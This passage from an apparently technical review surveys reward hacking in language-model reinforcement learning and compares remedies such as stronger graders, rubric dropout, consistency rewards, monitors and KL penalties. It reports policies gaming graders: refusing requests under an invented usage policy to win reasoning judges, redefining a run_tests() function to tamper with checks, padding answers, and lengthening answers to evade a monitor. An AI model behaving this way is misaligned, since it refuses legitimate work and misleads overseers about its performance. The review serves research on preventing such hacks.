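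The panel may have rejected some answers by mistake. On a separate set of expert-labelled answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the labels about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini scored only 4 to 6 points lower on that test, so accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of hacking in training.

A stronger grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. About 90% of the weight in the medical rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors. The policy trained with the stronger grader learned to write answers nearly three times as long. Judges using the rubric preferred these answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness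 by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated this reversal. These instructions were to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and to grade factual correctness by the number of false claims. A longer answer could therefore lose points even if its error rate was no higher.

The stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

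Biases in the judge are another weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a rubric judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They usually learned to do so sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. It scored 47.4 when trained on health questions without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 when trained with it.

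### Stronger judges and changing rubrics

A stronger judge can lead the policy to a more convincing hack. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. It used GPT-OSS-120B as the measure of true quality. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon began to score worse on this measure, while policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well.

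The policies got their high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On the benchmark's creative-writing questions, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The prompt for GPT-OSS-120B already included a rule meant to prevent such manipulation. Reasoning judges also need a lot of computing power, since the researchers used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

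One remedy that needs no extra grading is to keep changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. On many steps, a stock layout then earns no reward for satisfying "well organised".

An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with half the criteria removed scored 57.4% on science questions late in training, according to a stronger judge, compared with 50.4% with none removed. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

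Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. In one medical setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy, Yang and colleagues ran the same dropout method twice and got scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout got 23.2%.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each is independently removed with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved scores in all six comparisons.

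Other methods change the content of the rules. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the policy's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. The policy could then train for longer before quality declined. Without the penalties, some of these habits spread to most answers and to the reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

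### Rewarding answers that match their reasoning

Some graders check whether the reasoning supports the final answer, which is easier than checking whether the reasoning is valid. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this approach for multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. When they trained a policy on law questions by checking only its answers, the share of responses whose answer contradicted the reasoning rose from 7% to 31%.

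Their checker, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads the reasoning and lists the options that it supports. The policy loses reward if this list doesn't match its final answer or if the reasoning gives no clear verdict. Training has two stages:

1. On 500 questions, the policy earns reward for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. This makes the reasoning easy to check.
2. On the remaining questions, this layout is no longer required, and the reward depends on the right answer and on consistency.

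They also combined statements from the easiest questions into new, harder ones. The table shows averages over law and medicine, with DeepSeek-V3 judging consistency.

| Training | Right answer | Consistent | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| With two-stage consistency training | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| With two-stage training and new questions | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

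Consistency training alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and adding the new questions reversed the drop. Each training step took about 3.5 minutes instead of 2. Experts who rated 50 answers per subject found only small improvements of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

The 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 found, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model caught 40% and a 0.5-billion-parameter model only 21%. With either of the smaller checkers, a policy can therefore contradict itself and usually avoid the penalty. When Lin and colleagues trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker, the answers became simpler and more superficial, which made them easier for the checker to parse. When they used the larger checker but skipped the first stage, the policy similarly learned to write short, vague reasoning with little to contradict.

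The 7-billion-parameter model was useful only because its task was easy. When Lin and colleagues asked it to find any error in the reasoning, training produced no more answers that were both correct and consistent than training with answer checks alone. Consistency is also a weak standard, since the unsound derivation of 77 is consistent with its final answer.

### Penalising or discarding hacks during training

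Another approach adds a monitor that flags suspected hacks during training. One set of experiments compared such interventions on LeetCode problems with Qwen3-4B. The function run_tests() checked the policy's code, but the policy could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. This hack tampers with the check rather than giving a misleading answer. The model attempted it in 0.09% of answers before training, and hacked 79% of the time after training without any intervention.

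The researchers used a monitor either to take reward away from flagged answers (a penalty) or to leave those answers out of the update (screening). They trained three policies with each combination of monitor and intervention.

- With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.
- When the monitor gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, one of the three policies trained with the penalty still learned to hack.
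- A probe, which looks for signs of hacking in the model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate, but the penalty based on it prevented hacking in all three runs.
- A language-model judge was right only about half the time, though it caught most hacks. Its penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three policies trained with screening learned to hack. Both methods reduced learning considerably.

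They also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable and removing that instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to connect hacking with the instruction. This gave modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

A penalty can be too small even if the monitor is good. In the failed run with the 90% accurate monitor, passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The penalty took away the 3 points, so hacks earned on average

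0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but would also have punished honest answers more severely whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to template responses. In the earlier race between two strategies, the grader accepted the template 70% of the time and honest attempts 5% of the time. If a monitor flags a share c of templates and a share f of honest attempts, a penalty P makes the template less rewarding only if

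P(c − f) > 0.65.

If the monitor flags 90% of hacked answers (c = 0.9) and 10% of honest ones (f = 0.1), the penalty P must be above 0.81. If it flags 50% of hacked answers and 40% of honest ones, P must be above 6.5. If it flags both kinds of answer equally often, no penalty works.

The coding results probably apply to stock openers, which are as easy to recognise as a redefined function, but they are a poor guide to unsound derivations, which are much harder to spot. The panel that audited science solutions for Ren and colleagues caught 61% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. At those rates, P would have to be about 1.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. Moya and colleagues' audit correction reduces the harm to correct answers, but it also depends on auditors being able to recognise a hack.

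The policy can also learn to evade the monitor. In one coding run, the monitor was less accurate on long answers, and the policy's answers grew much longer. The monitor then flagged almost everything, so the few hacks it missed dominated the updates.

### KL penalties and early stopping

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score.

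For the two hacks compared in the previous section, the penalty is about 13.8β for collapsing onto a one-in-a-million template and only 3.0β for adding a minus sign to every answer. If each hack gains 0.65 in reward, as the template did in the race between two strategies, preventing the collapse takes a β above 0.65/13.8 ≈ 0.047, but preventing the minus sign takes a β above 0.22. (GRPO rescales rewards, so these values don't apply to it directly.)

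The penalty applies to improvements as well as hacks. A sound method that the starting model used once in a million samples would receive the same penalty of 13.8β, so a penalty strong enough to block the template could also block the method.

The evidence for KL penalties is weak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalties worked no better than stopping training early. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw no improvement from adding one, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policies exploited the rubrics despite a small penalty. However, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping the penalty is risky when rewards come from reward models or language-model judges.

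They propose penalising large gradients instead. They argue that hacks often depend on narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the answer would lose the high score. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and prevented a small policy from hacking its judge on school arithmetic. Estimating the penalty takes an extra gradient calculation. The theory doesn't cover flat regions where the reward is wrong, as when a judge accepts every variation on "Let's solve this step by step".

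Early stopping saves compute, but developers have to know when to stop. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have worked almost as well as using dropout, which reached a best score of 31.5%. However, the training judge's scores didn't show when to stop, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much for the same amount of text.

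Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, but the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

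Stopping early forgoes the further improvement possible with a better grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319, so even perfectly timed stopping with GPT-4o-mini would have missed about a quarter of that larger gain. Stopping at the peak also can't help if the measure used to find the peak misses the same flaws as the reward. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and judges without a rubric rated the policy's final answers to HealthBench questions slightly below the untrained model's.

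### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost | Known way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with bad answers | Faulty verifiers and judges | Ray: an existing checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers | Little compute; test answers need reliable labels | Misses patterns that nobody tests |
| Checking the untrained policy's answers | Weak tests | Zhang: correlation of 0.80 with later false positives | A stricter grader for comparison | Doesn't predict harm |
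| Retraining the judge | Empty answers | Zhao and colleagues: false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.1% | Labelled examples | New strings still pass |
| Removing the question from the judge's prompt | Empty answers in mathematics | Zhao and colleagues: false positives fell from 87.6% to 0% for one judge on GSM8K | Less context for the judge | Some judges still accept a lone symbol |
| Grading on a renamed copy | Lists in place of rules | Helff and colleagues: the gap between scores stayed near zero | Problems must allow renaming | Misses shortcuts that survive renaming |
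| Using the lowest step score | Padding and endless planning | Cheng and colleagues: over 200 steps of improvement instead of collapse at step 25 | A grader for every step | One empty step can get full marks |
| Rubrics for whole mathematics solutions | Unsound correct answers | Mang and colleagues: AIME problems with a sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6% | A stronger model to write and apply rubrics | A third of correct answers remained unsound |
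| Stronger rubric grader | False credit for criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues: about a seventh as many false credits | More expensive grading | Can't fix gaps in the rubric |
| Rubric dropout | Exploitation of fixed criteria | Yang and colleagues: gains of up to 7 points | No extra grading | Quality still declines, only more slowly |
| Consistency reward | Answers that contradict their reasoning | Lin and colleagues: consistency rose from 75% to 92% | 75% more time per step | Accepts consistent errors; tiny checkers miss most contradictions |
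| Penalty for flagged answers | Recognisable hacks | Coding experiments: about 0% hacking with a perfect monitor | Less learning when the monitor errs | Penalty too small, or policy evades the monitor |
| Screening out flagged answers | Recognisable hacks | Coding experiments: 0.9% hacking with a perfect monitor | Fewer answers to learn from | Missed hacks can dominate updates |
| Audit correction | Accepted wrong answers | Moya and colleagues: 95.2% correct instead of 2.2% | Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | Depends on accurate audits |
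| KL penalty | Drift from the starting model | Gao and colleagues: no better than stopping early | Slows useful changes too | Small changes to the text incur little penalty |
| Penalty on large gradients | Hacks that depend on narrow reward peaks | Ackermann and colleagues: better results than a KL penalty | An extra gradient calculation | No guarantee where wrong rewards cover a broad region |
| Early stopping | Decline after a peak | Yang and colleagues: peak near step 240 of 600 | Any later learning; an independent measure | The measure may share the reward's blind spot |
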